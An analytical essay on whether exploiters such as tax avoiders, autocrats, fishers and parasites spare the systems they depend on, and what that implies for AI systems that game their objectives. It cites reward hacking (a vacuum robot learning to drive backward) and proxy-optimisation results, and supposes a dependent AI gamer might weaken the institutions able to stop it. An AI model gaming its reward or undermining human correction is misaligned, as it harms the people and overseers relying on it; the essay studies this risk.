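# Whether exploiters spare the systems they depend on, and whether AI systems would

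## The argument that gamers spare what they live on

A drug company that wants to pay less tax can sell its patents to a subsidiary in a low-tax country and then pay that subsidiary royalties for using them. The profit then appears where the tax rate is lowest, although the research and sales stay where they were. The company still needs the high-tax state's courts to stop rivals from copying the drug, a currency that holds its value, and customers (or their insurers) with enough income to pay. Taxes fund a good part of this, so the company would be in serious trouble if the state whose taxes it avoids collapsed.

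Many people and firms that exploit rules are in the same position. Tax avoiders and banks have long exploited states and markets with great skill, yet most of those states and markets are still standing, perhaps because the exploiters needed them and held back. AI systems exploit rules too, and some researchers fear that very capable ones would do so with catastrophic results. But if AI systems also need human institutions, they might hold back for the same reason. The *dependence argument* is that gamers who need a system will limit their gaming enough to avoid destroying it. The *host system* is whatever the gamer exploits and draws gains from, such as a state, a market or a currency.

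### Gaming, hacks and Goodhart's law

To game a set of rules is to get a reward or advantage that the rules offer while defeating their purpose. This is nearly the same as what the security technologist Bruce Schneier calls a "hack". *A Hacker's Mind* (Schneier, 2023) defines a hack as any means of subverting a system's rules in unintended ways, and treats tax loopholes as vulnerabilities in a code that doesn't run on a computer. The definition also includes a victim, since a hack comes "at the expense of someone else affected by the system" (quoted in *A Hacker's Mind (Book Review)*). According to Programmable Mutter's *Today's hackers wear green eyeshades, not mirrorshades*, Schneier's prime example is the investor Peter Thiel, who put his PayPal shares into a Roth IRA, an American retirement account whose gains go untaxed, and turned them into $5 billion.

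Tax avoidance is gaming in this sense because the law permits it. Tax evasion, such as hiding income from the tax office or lying about it, is illegal. Schneier isn't strict about the difference. In an interview, the Ash Center's *Hacking to harm and heal democracy*, he says tax loopholes are "not illegal", but in the first chapter of his earlier book *Liars and Outliers* (2012), he writes of companies that move profits offshore to "evade" taxes. The difference matters to the dependence argument because an avoider's gain depends on courts holding the tax office to the letter of the code. The avoider therefore needs the rule of law in a way that someone who hides cash does not.

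Two other kinds of gaming will come up often. *Regulatory arbitrage* means arranging business to fall under a lighter rule without changing its substance, as when a bank moves loans into a separate company because the rules there require less capital to absorb losses. *Reward hacking* means an AI system gaming the score or grader used to train or test it. Harvard Magazine retells an example from Schneier's book, in which a programmer who wanted his robot vacuum cleaner to stop bumping into things trained it to avoid triggering the bumper sensors on its front, and it learned to drive backward.

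All of these exploit a gap between a rule or measure and the purpose behind it. For measures, the usual name for the trouble is *Goodhart's law*, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy that statistical regularities tend to collapse once someone leans on them for control. The popular version is that a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four mechanisms:

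- *Regressional*: the measure equals the true goal plus some random error, so whoever picks the highest scores also picks the largest errors. No imperfect measure escapes this.
- *Extremal*: hard pushing moves the world into a region where the old link between measure and goal no longer holds. A wind gauge may read too low once the wind exceeds what its makers designed it for.
- *Causal*: someone acts on the measure in a way that bypasses the goal, like a teacher who changes the grades.
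- *Adversarial*: another party, with aims of its own, sees which measure the regulator has chosen and works on that.

Tax avoidance mostly involves the adversarial mechanism, but the extremal mechanism should make people careful about arguing from the human record to AI. That record comes from gamers with ordinary human abilities, so it is weak evidence about what happens when someone games a system much harder.

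### The worry, and the reply to it

Some researchers worry that strong optimisation of a flawed measure could end in catastrophe. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, quoted in Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization*, points out that a system whose objective covers only some variables will often set the others to extreme values, including ones that people care about: "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell gave this a mathematical form in 2020. In their model, every good feature of the world uses up some of a limited stock of resources, and the optimiser maximises a proxy that covers only some of those features. If it reaches the proxy's maximum, every feature left out ends up at its lowest possible value, because any resources spent on those features could have gone into the proxy. A weak optimiser may never get near that point, but a strong one might,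 and the result would be a disaster if the neglected features included a habitable climate or a working government. Manheim and Garrabrant likewise think Goodhart effects are especially critical for AI because the damage grows with the power behind the optimisation.

The dependence argument replies that real gamers are not indifferent to everything their measure leaves out, since some of it keeps them going. In steps:

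1. Skilled human gamers, such as tax avoiders and banks, needed their host systems.
2. This need kept them from destroying those systems.
3. AI systems that game would have a like need of human institutions.
4. So their gaming would be bounded too.

This argument is a reconstruction that combines existing ideas. Schneier writes about parasites on social systems, and economists have modelled tax havens as parasites on other states, but the full argument from tax havens to AI should not be attributed to him or to them.

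The second premise has more in it than appears at first. It gives a cause. That tax avoiders needed the state, and that the state survived, could both be true while the need did none of the work. Perhaps tax inspectors caught enough of them. Perhaps they weren't skilled enough to do worse, or a government stepped in with public money before the damage spread. There is also a problem of selection: anyone who looks around for host systems will mostly find the ones that survived. *Liars and Outliers* lists some that didn't. Some early online games collapsed because so many players cheated, and senior executives at WorldCom, Enron and Adelphia inflated the share price through fraudulent accounts, collected huge bonuses and destroyed the companies that paid them. (The executives committed fraud, so they were not gamers in the narrow sense. But they did live off their host, and they killed it.)

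The third premise is a prediction, and it holds only if AI systems resemble tax avoiders in more than their dependence. The vacuum cleaner depended on its owner for electricity and repairs, but as far as the story goes, this had no influence on what it learned. Dependence restrains an exploiter only if other conditions are also met, such as the exploiter looking far enough ahead and having no substitute for its host.

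### Three things "bounded" could mean

Someone who concludes that AI gaming would be bounded may mean that the host survives, that the damage is small, or that people can repair the damage afterwards. One of these can be true while another is false, and the argument supports some much better than others.

An example of Neth's shows the difference. Suppose that only happiness (*x*) and beauty (*y*) matter, and that the value of the world is *x* + *y*. Limited resources keep 2^*x* + 2^*y* from exceeding 20, and neither *x* nor *y* can fall below zero. The best possible world has about 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. A system starts from a world with 3 of each, worth 6, and maximises happiness alone because nobody knew how to measure beauty. It pushes happiness up to about 4.25 and beauty down to zero, so the total falls from 6 to about 4.25.

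It falls no further because beauty has a minimum. Neth emphasises this and uses it to argue against the more alarming reading of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's results. Their theorem on unlimited harm applies only if some neglected feature can fall low enough. In the example, a system that starts with 2 each of happiness and beauty, for a total of 4, raises the total slightly by maximising happiness alone. If beauty could fall to −10, the total would end at about −5.7. The mathematics doesn't determine how low such features can fall in the real world.

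The dependence argument can be read as a claim that gamers have a reason of their own to stop early. To put this into the example, we have to assume, as Neth does not, that happiness becomes impossible if beauty drops below 1. A system that maximises happiness will then always keep beauty at exactly 1. Happiness comes to about 4.17 and the total to 5.17, which is better than 4.25 but still clearly worse than the 6 it started from. The system preserves what it depends on, but the damage isn't small, and the system has no reason to make it smaller, because any beauty above 1 reduces happiness and gives the system nothing it needs.

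So need by itself supports the first reading, but it supports the second only as far as the gamer's needs coincide with everyone else's. A multinational needs commercial courts, but it may have little use for family courts or rural hospitals. A host can also survive without serving its purpose. According to the review *A Hacker's Mind—How the Elites Exploit the System* (2023), when Schneier writes about how systems fail, he means that their goals are subverted, not that they malfunction. A tax system that collects reliably from employees and shopkeepers but hardly at all from the largest firms hasn't malfunctioned, since it still processes its returns every year, but it no longer spreads the cost of government fairly.

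Repair depends on other people. In an essay on the book, Schneier writes that once the people in charge of a system learn of a hack, they can change the rules to stop it or let it become part of the system. When a Formula 1 team turned up with a six-wheeled car in 1975, the rule book didn't mention the number of wheels, and the governing body soon added a rule requiring four. Tax loopholes can take years or longer to close, Schneier told the Ash Center, while people patch their computers weekly or monthly. Sometimes the people who would have to repair the system benefit from the hack. Gerrymandering, the drawing of electoral districts to favour one party, is one of his examples of a hack that undermines democracy, and the legislators who could forbid it may owe their seats to it. He adds that the rich are better placed to get their hacks accepted because they can influence the people who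 decide. The third reading is therefore reassuring only if legislatures and courts still work and can keep up, and it has little to do with the gamer's own restraint.

Whether the host survives also depends on which system counts as the host. Enron's executives ruined Enron, but the American stock market survived and Congress tightened the accounting rules. The fear about AI concerns the outermost system, where there may be no larger institution left to repair the damage.

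### Parasites, as comfort and as warning

The dependence argument draws on a comforting comparison from biology. A parasite that kills its host too quickly loses its food, so one might expect surviving parasites to be fairly moderate. Schneier has used the same comparison for more than a decade, but he draws a less comforting lesson from it.

Schneier (2011), in *Status Report*, wrote that all complex systems contain parasites and that a system will tolerate them as long as they are "not too numerous or too effective". That condition concerns the number and strength of the parasites as a whole, and doesn't require any of them to hold back for the system's sake. *Liars and Outliers* lists companies that shift profits offshore alongside tapeworms, spammers and thieves in a bazaar, and describes what happens when there are too many of them: people can't be secure in their property, the honest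 grow suspicious of everyone, and society no longer seems to provide the benefits that made it worth supporting. The state could collapse even if each tax avoider needed it badly and took only an amount that it could easily bear from one avoider.

In Schneier's account, other people do most of the work of restraining parasites, through four kinds of pressure: morals, reputation, laws and security systems. If he is right, premise 2 is wrong or incomplete about why gamers hold back, and the good behaviour of past gamers would be weak evidence about AI systems that those pressures affected less.

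He also doesn't think that the pressures have always been enough. Schneier (2012), in *The Big Idea*, asks how to keep society's parasites from destroying society's systems, and says that a small minority of them almost did so in the 2008 financial crisis. In *A Hacker's Mind*, as quoted in the Associated Press' *Digital Tech Advances, AI Spur Hacking of Society*, he writes that hacking "is parasitical" and that mostly the rich and powerful do it, at everyone else's expense. A second-hand summary, To Summarise's *New Book Summary*, adds that a hack that is too successful can destroy the system it exploits. If that summary is accurate, Schneier thinks exploiters may destroy a system even though they depend on it.

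*The Big Idea* gives an example of how that can happen. Fishermen as a group will survive if a few of them overfish, but once driftnets arrive, a handful of boats, or even one, can collapse the stock. A fisherman who switches to a driftnet catches more, but his need for fish next year stays the same. Schneier's own concern in that passage is that technology in general makes each defection more dangerous, and he later came to expect AI systems to hack at a speed and scale that people can't match.

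## When dependence makes an exploiter hold back

### Roving and stationary bandits

The best-known account of why an exploiter might look after its victims comes from the economist Mancur Olson, who got the idea from reading about a Chinese warlord. In the 1920s, warlords ruled much of China and taxed the people in their territories heavily. One of them, Feng Yu-hsiang, used his army to hunt down bandits, and most people in his territory apparently much preferred him to the bandits. This is surprising at first, because Feng stayed and kept taking from them, while the bandits left after each robbery.

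Olson (1993), in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, explains the preference by what each kind of thief stands to gain. A *roving bandit* takes whatever he can carry, since anything he leaves will go to the next gang. His victims then have little reason to grow or build anything, and soon there is little to steal. A *stationary bandit* keeps other thieves out and comes back regularly for part of the harvest. He wants there to be a harvest, so he leaves people enough to make work worthwhile and stops others from robbing or killing them. He may even pay for a road if it raises taxable output by enough. Olson thinks that governments of large populations normally began in this way, rather than through a social contract. (Armed groups in eastern Congo have done something similar around mines whose output was easy to tax.)

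Olson's name for what restrains the stationary bandit is an *encompassing interest*, a stake in a society so large that its holder bears much of the loss he causes there. An autocrat who collects a third of the national income loses about 33 cents whenever he makes the country a dollar poorer. Olson rejects the comparison with a wolf and prefers a rancher, who protects his cattle and gives them water. (A rancher also sends them to slaughter.)

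The autocrat's one-third share also limits what he does for his subjects. He will spend on roads or courts only until the last dollar spent adds three dollars to the national income, because he gets back a third of whatever it adds. He won't build a road that would add two dollars to it for each dollar spent, although the country would be better off with the road.

### How much a dependent ruler takes

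Olson and the economist Martin McGuire turned this into a formal model in 1996, which McGuire (2001) restates in *Failures in Governance*. In the model, the rulers earn a fraction *F* of the country's market income from their own land or businesses, and they tax all income at a rate *t*. Before spending on public goods, their total share of output is *F* + (1 − *F*)*t*, which is their own earnings plus the tax on everyone else's.

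Taxes also shrink output, because people work and invest less when they keep less. Suppose output is 100 without taxes and 100(1 − *t*) at tax rate *t*. The rulers' income is then 100(1 − *t*) × (*F* + (1 − *F*)*t*), and the rate that maximises it is (1 − 2*F*) / (2 − 2*F*), or zero if *F* is above one half.

| Rulers' share of market income | Tax rate they choose | Output | Rulers' income | Everyone else's income |
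|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 1/4 | 33% | 67 | 33 | 33 |
| 1/2 | 0% | 100 | 50 | 50 |

These figures are illustrative and would change if output responded differently to taxes. In the last row, a tax of 1% would move about 0.5 from the rest of the economy to the rulers but also reduce the rulers' own earnings by about 0.5, so they have no reason to tax.

All three sets of rulers depend on this economy for all their money, look far ahead and know exactly what their taxes do. Yet the rulers in the first row halve the country's output and leave everyone else with half of what they would have had under the rulers in the last row. They stop at 50% because a higher rate would bring in less, which is the same reason the happiness-maximising system in the earlier example kept just enough beauty to go on. The outcomes differ because the rulers in each row bear a different share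 of the damage. Olson names real rulers who went about as far as those in the first row: the Bourbon kings of France on the eve of the Revolution, the Habsburg kings of Spain and, eventually, the Roman Empire.

McGuire also finds that rulers who tax for their own benefit spend too little on upkeep, such as courts and the protection of property, because they get back only part of the value it adds. But McGuire (2015) shows in *Investment in Public Capital, Distribution, and Governance* that heavy taxation can shrink the tax base so much that a selfish ruler invests more than a better one would, to make up some of the loss.

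A large stake in a host protects only the parts that its rulers can't treat differently from their own. McGuire describes a government that serves its own people perfectly but also controls an "internal colony", such as an ethnic minority within its borders, which it can tax at a different rate. It taxes the colony as a selfish autocrat would, at the rate that brings in the most revenue, and gives it only as many public goods as pay for themselves in extra tax. If the colony yields enough, the government's own people pay no tax at all.

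### Sparing the host or seizing it

The rulers discussed so far expect to stay in power. Olson points out that an autocrat who thinks only about the next year gains by seizing any asset worth more than the tax it would yield that year, which must be nearly every asset. He also gains by repudiating his debts and printing money. If he has no reason to care about the future at all, he becomes a roving bandit again.

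A simple model, with purely illustrative numbers, shows how patient an exploiter must be to hold back. A host is worth *S* to whoever seizes it, and it yields *yS* in every period in which the exploiter spares it. The *discount factor* *d*, between 0 and 1, is the value of a gain one period later as a fraction of the same gain now. Sparing the host forever is therefore worth *yS* + *dyS* + *d*²*yS* + … = *yS* / (1 − *d*), while seizing it brings in *S* once. Sparing is worth at least as much as seizing only if *y* ≥ 1 − *d*.

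If the host yields 5% a year, *d* has to be at least 0.95. At that discount factor, a gain 13 or 14 years away is worth half as much as the same gain today. A family firm or a king with an heir might look that far ahead. A manager who expects to change jobs in three years probably doesn't look that far ahead on his employer's behalf.

The risk of losing the host also shortens an exploiter's horizon. Suppose a king has a discount factor of 0.97, which would otherwise make him patient enough to hold back, but faces a 3% chance each year of being overthrown. He then values next year's income at 0.97 × 0.97, or about 0.94, and seizing becomes the better choice. Olson uses this to explain why subjects might sincerely wish their king a long life, and why so many societies put up with hereditary succession although the king's son is hardly ever the best person for the job. War has a similar effect,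 because a ruler who is sure of ruling somewhere but unsure which provinces he will hold next year has a short horizon in each of them.

If ten exploiters share the yield equally and any one of them could seize the whole host, each gets only 0.5% of *S* a year from sparing it, so *d* has to reach 0.995. At that level, a gain about 138 years away is still worth half as much as the same gain today. Even that is enough only if each exploiter trusts the other nine to spare the host. If each of the nine has a 1% chance of seizing it each year, the chance that none of them does so in a given year is about 91%. Even an exploiter with unlimited patience could then expect a total of only about 6% of *S* from holding back, so it would do far better to seize the host first.

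Substitutes also weaken restraint. Suppose an exploiter that ruins its host can move on and collect *wS* per period elsewhere, starting in the next period. Sparing the host is then worthwhile only if *y* ≥ (1 − *d*) + *dw*. With a yield of 5% and a discount factor of 0.97, restraint ends once *w* is above about 0.021. A substitute that yields less than half as much as the host can therefore be enough, because the exploiter also keeps what it seized. This applies only to income that the exploiter must leave the host to collect, such as income from a new valley for an army that can occupy one at a time. Income it would have in any case doesn't affect the choice. Bank owners who have looted their own banks faced a version of this calculation, with other people covering the losses.

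So far the exploiter has always known that it was seizing the host, but often it only takes a bit more each year without knowing how much the host can bear. Even a patient exploiter that needs its host can then take too much by mistake. With the same yield of 5% and discount factor of 0.97, a spared host is worth about 1.67*S*. Taking an extra 1% of *S* every year, at some risk that the host breaks down, is worthwhile if the yearly risk is below about 0.6%. An exploiter who believes the risk is that low when it is really 5% will go ahead and get on average only about 0.76*S*, less than half of what restraint would have brought.

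Even an exploiter who makes no mistake can still endanger its host. If the risk really is just under 0.6% a year, taking the extra 1% is the right choice for the exploiter, but over a century that risk adds up to a roughly 45% chance that the host breaks down.

### The five conditions

The models point to five things that dependence needs before it will restrain anyone:

1. *Real need of the host.* The host, kept going, has to bring in a lot compared with what the exploiter could get by using it up.
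2. *A long horizon.* The exploiter has to care about distant gains and expect to be around to collect them.
3. *A large share in the damage.* The harm has to fall on the exploiter to a large extent, and not mostly on other people.
4. *No substitute for the host.* There must be no refuge, bailout or other source of income that would let the exploiter do without it.
5. *Knowledge of the danger.* The exploiter has to know which of its actions endanger the host, and roughly how much.

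Meeting one condition strongly can partly make up for meeting another weakly. For example, a host that yields 20% a year will restrain an exploiter whose discount factor is only 0.8. But if one condition fails badly enough, the others can't make up for it. If the substitute is as good as the host, even a very patient exploiter won't hold back. An exploiter who meets most of the conditions may still do a great deal of harm, as the ruler with the 50% tax does.

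### Rulers who want power

All of this assumes that the exploiter wants income. The economist Tyler Cowen doubts that this is true of rulers. In Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?*, he suggests that Stalin and Mao may have been maximising personal power, or something more idiosyncratic. He adds that a stationary bandit has more at stake than a roving one, so he might resist liberalisation more fiercely because he fears that a richer and freer population would get rid of him.

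Olson has part of an answer. He says that most of what autocrats cost their societies comes from their appetite for military power, prestige and more territory, rather than for palaces, and that satisfying the Soviet dictators took a large part of Soviet output. A ruler who wants tanks needs a productive country almost as much as one who wants gold. That gives him a reason to hold back as long as whatever makes the country richer also makes him stronger.

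Dependence does not always make an exploiter hold back. *When is a State Predatory?* (Robinson 2001) models a ruling group that can invest in infrastructure, which raises everyone's output but also makes it easier for people outside the group to organise and take power. As long as the benefits of power are small, a larger stake in the economy makes the rulers invest more, as Olson would expect. Once the benefits are large enough to be worth fighting over, a larger stake means the rulers gain more from infrastructure but also lose more if it helps their rivals. Robinson shows that the second effect can outweigh the first, so that a larger stake makes the rulers invest less. This happens most easily in countries with rich natural resources and few skilled workers.

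Patience can make things worse in the same way. Suppose a ruler receives a completely secure income of 50 a year. A road that costs nothing to build would raise this to 55 but add a 5% chance each year of losing power for good. A ruler who cares only about this year builds the road. A ruler with a discount factor of 0.95 does not, because the secure income is worth 1,000 and the riskier one about 564. The threshold is a discount factor of two thirds, and every ruler more patient than that prefers to keep the country poor.

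Robinson thinks that neither the size of rulers' stakes nor the length of their horizons explains the evidence on which regimes promote development. If he's right, a long horizon and a large stake protect the host only while it poses no threat to the exploiter. A gamer threatened by its host would keep the host alive but weaken the parts of it that could end the gaming. That would make it harder for people to repair the damage afterwards.

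### Many exploiters and one host

Most real gamers are also not in the position of a king. There are a great many tax avoiders, and although they all need the state, it doesn't follow that each of them has a reason to hold back. In an earlier book, *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), Olson argues that rational, self-interested members of a large group won't act for their common interest unless someone forces them to or rewards each of them separately. He adds that this holds even if everyone in the group agrees on the goal and on how to reach it. Knowing about the danger therefore doesn't by itself solve the problem.

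Suppose that a thousand gamers live off a state, and that each could make it more secure by giving up a million dollars of gains. Each sacrifice would be worth a hundred million dollars to the group, but the gamer who made it would get only a thousandth of that, a hundred thousand dollars, and so would lose nine hundred thousand. Everyone will therefore prefer *free-riding*, which means enjoying a shared good and leaving its upkeep to others. If there were only ten gamers, each sacrifice would bring ten million dollars to the one who made it, and some of them would presumably make it. Olson expects small groups to make some voluntary effort, though usually less than would be best for them, with the largest members doing more than their share.

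The ecologist Garrett Hardin made the same point in *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968), using a pasture open to all. Each herdsman decides whether to add one more animal. He keeps all the proceeds from selling it but bears only a fraction of the cost of overgrazing, which all the herdsmen share. They therefore all keep adding animals until the pasture is ruined. With a hundred herdsmen, adding an animal profits its owner until it does a hundred times as much damage as it earns. Olson reaches the same figure for American lobbies. A typical lobby represents less than 1% of the country's earning capacity, so it has an incentive to stop only when the favours it wins cost society at least a hundred times what its members gain.

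An open fishery, which the economist H. Scott Gordon analysed in 1954, is a less dramatic and perhaps more common case. Suppose each boat's yearly catch is worth 20 − *n* when *n* boats go out, once the fish stock has adjusted, and each boat costs 4 a year to run. With eight boats, the total catch is worth 96 and the profit is 64, the maximum for this fishery. But a ninth boat would still earn 11 at a cost of 4, so someone sends one out. Boats keep joining until there are sixteen, each earning 4 and costing 4. There is then no profit, and the total catch is a third smaller than it was with eight boats. If better engines cut the running cost from 4 to 1, the number of boats rises to nineteen and the total catch falls to 19, so cheaper fishing leaves every crew catching less, even though they all depend on the fish.

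The political scientist Elinor Ostrom replied that people who share a resource often foresee this and act to prevent it. In *Governing the Commons* (1990) she collected cases in which villagers, fishers and farmers had kept a shared resource productive for a long time, in some cases for centuries. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 forbade anyone to send more cows to the summer pasture than he could feed over the winter. Fishers at Alanya in Turkey, who had been fighting over the best places, made a list of fishing spots and drew lots for them each September. Each boat moved to the next spot every day, so everyone got a turn at the good ones. The system needed few inspectors, because anyone who took a good spot out of turn would meet the fisher whose turn it was.

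Ostrom found that the lasting arrangements shared several features. It was clear who could use the resource. The rules suited local conditions, and the users had a say in changing them. The users, or people who answered to them, kept watch, and penalties started small and grew with repeated offences. Users had easy ways to settle disputes, and the government let them run their own affairs. She also described commons where such arrangements had failed or never formed. In laboratory versions of the problem, people do much better when they can talk to each other, and researchers have since run similar tests on groups of language models.

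Hardin later limited his claim to an "unmanaged commons" in an encyclopedia entry at Econlib. He also noted that when countries extended their exclusive fishing rights to 200 miles from shore in the 1970s, they only turned one large commons into many national ones.

Ostrom's cases support the dependence argument to some extent. The villagers of Törbel presumably made and enforced rules because they needed the pasture. But their need restrained them through rules, which gamers get round. A farmer could perhaps have done so by buying in hay to get more cows through the winter. Restraint also required neighbours who stayed for generations and could see each other's cows. If tax avoiders and banks held back for similar reasons, someone must have been watching and punishing them, much as in Schneier's account of parasites.

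### What parasites actually do

In biology, restraint can come about without any rules. For a long time most biologists took the comforting view that parasites evolve towards harmlessness. The biologists Roy Anderson and Robert May replaced this in 1982 with what people now call the *trade-off theory* of virulence, where virulence means the harm that a parasite does to its host. They asked how many new infections a single infected host causes in a population with no immunity. In a simple form, this number is

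*R*₀ = *βN* / (*μ* + *α* + *γ*)

where *N* is the number of hosts that could catch the disease and *β* is the rate at which it passes between them. The bottom line adds up the three ways in which an infection ends: the host dies of something else (*μ*), dies of the disease (*α*) or recovers (*γ*). Strains with a higher *R*₀ generally crowd out the others.

If *α* could fall without affecting anything else, harmless strains would outcompete the others, but usually it can't. A strain that multiplies faster does more harm, but it also produces more copies to pass on, or takes longer for the host to clear. Suppose a mild strain infects one new host a week for four weeks, a moderate strain three a week for three weeks, and a deadly strain five a week for one week. The moderate strain spreads best, causing nine new infections, compared with four for the mild strain and five for the deadly one.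 The best level of virulence for the strain can be low, moderate or very high, depending on how harm and transmission are related.

The standard example is myxomatosis, a viral disease that Australia released in 1950 to get rid of its wild rabbits. The original strain killed more than 99% of the rabbits it infected. The virologist Frank Fenner and his colleagues collected strains from the wild, tested them on laboratory rabbits with no resistance, and found that somewhat milder strains had taken over within a few years. Mosquitoes carry the virus from sores on the rabbit's skin, so rabbits that die within two weeks or heal quickly infect few others.

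Even in this famous case of a parasite becoming gentler, the strains that took over still killed between 70 and 95% of the laboratory rabbits. Wild rabbits fared better over time, but largely because they evolved resistance, and some strains that researchers collected in the 1990s were again extremely lethal to rabbits without that resistance. Like the ruler who takes half, the disease went on doing enormous damage, though the rabbits survived as a species.

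Other deadly diseases have stayed deadly, in most cases because one of the five conditions fails:

- Rabbit haemorrhagic disease, another virus, reached Australia's wild rabbits in 1995 and kills most infected adults within days. Flies pick it up from carcasses, so it can go on spreading after its host has died.
- The chytrid fungus has wiped out dozens of frog and other amphibian species. It also lives on species that tolerate it, which keep it going while a vulnerable species dies out.
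- Marek's disease in chickens has become more lethal over the decades. The vaccines keep birds alive but don't stop them from passing on the virus, and experiments have shown that strains which would otherwise kill a bird too fast to spread can spread from vaccinated ones. The vaccine has roughly the effect of a bailout.
- When several strains share one host, a strain that multiplies slowly gains little by it, because the others use up the host anyway. Theory predicts higher virulence in such cases, for the same reason that Hardin's herdsmen overgraze.

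Biology gives some support to the idea that dependence restrains exploiters, and it fits the five conditions fairly well. But the restraint came from a process that is mostly unavailable to gamers. The myxoma virus had no foresight. It became milder because there were millions of rabbits and many strains, and the strains that killed too quickly left fewer descendants. A very large number of rabbits died in the process. A country has one tax system and one currency, and if its gamers wreck them, there is no large group of similar countries where gentler gamers have meanwhile done better. Gamers would need foresight to achieve what selection did for the virus, and they would have to get it right the first time.

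## Tax avoiders and the states they need

It is easy to show that tax avoiders need the state. Whether this is what limits them is much less clear.

### What a royalty payment relies on

Take the drug company from the beginning again, with invented figures. Its drug brings in €1,000 million a year in a rich country that taxes profits at 25%. Making and selling the drug costs €300 million, so the company would owe €175 million on a profit of €700 million. To pay less, it does the following:

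1. It sells the patent to a subsidiary in a haven with a 5% tax rate. Most governments require the price that unrelated parties would have agreed on, the *arm's-length price*. But Hines (2004), in *Do Tax Havens Flourish?*, points out that such a price is often impossible to pin down for intangible goods, which leaves the company a good deal of discretion.
2. The haven subsidiary licenses the patent to the sales subsidiary in the rich country for €600 million a year. The royalty counts as a cost, so the taxable profit there drops to €100 million. This works only if the law treats the two subsidiaries as separate persons and their contract as binding.
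3. The royalty leaves the country. Many countries tax royalties on the way out, and at 20% that would come to €120 million. A tax treaty can reduce this to nothing, and companies have often sent payments through a third country because it had the right treaties.
4. Pharmacies sell the drug to patients in the rich country at a price high enough to cover the royalty.

The company now pays €25 million in the rich country and €30 million in the haven, which saves it €120 million a year. A 20% tax on outgoing royalties would have cancelled the whole saving, so the company needs the treaty as much as the haven. If the courts didn't enforce the patent, competitors would push the price down until there was little profit to move.

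Companies can do much the same with loans, by having a subsidiary in a high-tax country borrow from one in a tax haven and deduct the interest. This also requires courts that enforce contracts, so the first premise of the dependence argument looks right for this kind of avoider.

### Why havens are well governed

Avoiders also need a lot from the haven. *Which Countries Become Tax Havens?* (Dharmapala and Hines, 2006) found that havens, about 15% of countries, are small, rich and unusually well governed. It measured governance with an index that combines several ratings, including political stability, the rule of law and control of corruption. For a typical country with under a million people, moving from Brazil's governance score to Portugal's raised the estimated chance of being a haven from 24% to 63%.

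Causation could run the other way, since the income from being a haven might pay for good government. To check, Dharmapala and Hines used the origin of each country's legal system (British, French and so on) to predict how well governed it would be, and the effect was at least as large. They nevertheless call it an "association" in the journal version, *Which countries become tax havens?* (2009), having earlier called it an "impact".

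Their explanation is that a low tax rate attracts few investors to a country whose government might take their money. American firms' investment responds much more strongly to tax differences among well-governed countries than among badly governed ones.

But investors who need a well-governed haven don't need any particular one. Dainoff's *Outlaw Heaven* describes how offshore money began to leave the Bahamas after the 1967 election ended white minority rule. Much of it went to the Cayman Islands, where George Town had had one paved road and no telephone system a few years earlier. The Caymans were still a British colony under British common law, and their legislature passed banking laws that bankers had helped draft.

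### The market for concealment

The economists Joel Slemrod and John Wilson model havens as parasites on the tax revenue of other states. In the working paper, Slemrod and Wilson (2006), in *Tax Competition with Parasitic Tax Havens*, whose journal version appeared in 2009, havens sell "concealment services" to firms at a price *p* per unit. A firm that buys *c* units per euro of income keeps a share *s* of that income away from the tax office. Each further unit hides less than the one before, and the more the government spends on enforcement, the less each unit achieves. If the fees aren't tax-deductible, a firm facing a tax rate *t* buys concealment until

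*t* × (extra share hidden by one more unit) = *p*

which means that it stops when another unit would cost as much as the tax it saves. Whether the state can bear the loss doesn't enter into it.

Tax havens cost other countries more than the missing revenue. Firms and governments both spend resources, firms to hide income and governments to find it. Governments also set lower tax rates than they otherwise would, because a higher rate leads firms to hide more income as well as move investment abroad.

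Small countries become tax havens because they have more to gain per resident than large ones. A country that gives up taxing capital has to raise the money less efficiently, which costs each resident about the same whatever the size of the population. The profit from selling concealment doesn't grow with the population, so each resident's share is far larger in a small country. The 35 havens that the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, listed in 2000 had an average population of 284,000, and 27 of them were island nations.

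In the model, closing some havens can leave every country better off, including the havens that remain. The largest havens barely gain from being havens, so they lose little or nothing by stopping. Once they stop, concealment becomes scarcer and its price rises, so the remaining havens earn more. Firms also hide less, and other governments can spend less on enforcement.

As a rough illustration, suppose that there are 40 identical havens, that each one's cost of supplying another unit rises in proportion to its sales, and that the share of income a firm hides grows with the square root of the units it buys. If 20 of the havens close, the price rises by about 26%, the share of income that firms hide falls by about a fifth, and each remaining haven's profit rises by almost 60%.

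Slemrod and Wilson prove the result only for closing a small enough number of the larger havens. Small havens might well lose if all of them had to close, which may be why governments find it easier to agree on modest restrictions than on sweeping ones.

Dharmapala and Hines object that a country selling this kind of help would need corrupt officials, whereas havens score well on measures of corruption. This objection seems to count only against the word "concealment". Wilson (2014) explains in *Tax Havens in a World of Competing Countries* that the model doesn't distinguish legal profit shifting from illegal evasion, and an honest official can register a patent-holding company.

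### How much states lose

*Global profit shifting, 1975–2023*, by Gidron, Wier and Zucman, gives the newest estimates. It compares the profits that foreign-owned and local firms make per euro of wages, and counts the foreign-owned firms' excess as profit shifted into the country. In Ireland in 2015, foreign-owned firms made about eight euros of profit for every euro they paid in wages, while local firms made about fifty cents. *The Missing Profits of Nations* (Tørsløv, Wier and Zucman, 2022) had used the same method for 2015.

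| Year | Share of multinationals' foreign profits shifted to havens | Tax lost, as a share of corporate tax revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 4% | under 1% |
| 2000 | about 20% | 3.6% |
| 2010 | about 22% | 5.9% |
| 2015 | 36% | 8.4% |
| 2023 | 34% | 7.6% |

The 2023 share comes to $1,038 billion. The figures before 2015 are less certain because they were calculated by assuming that American firms always did about half of the shifting. The EU Tax Observatory, a research group, had earlier estimated that firms shifted $1 trillion in 2022 and that this cost almost 10% of corporate tax revenue, according to Agence Europe's *EU Tax Observatory deplores increase in transfer of profits by multinational companies*.

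Corporate tax revenue has nevertheless kept pace with world income since 1975. Corporate profits rose from 14% to 20% of world income over the same period, so revenue would have grown faster than income if the tax rate on profits had stayed constant. But the average effective rate fell from 27% in 1967 to 20% in 2023. Profit shifting directly accounts for only a small part of this fall. Without it, revenue in 2023 would have been about 8% higher, and the effective rate would have been between 21% and 22%. Governments also cut their tax rates, partly to compete with each other for investment.

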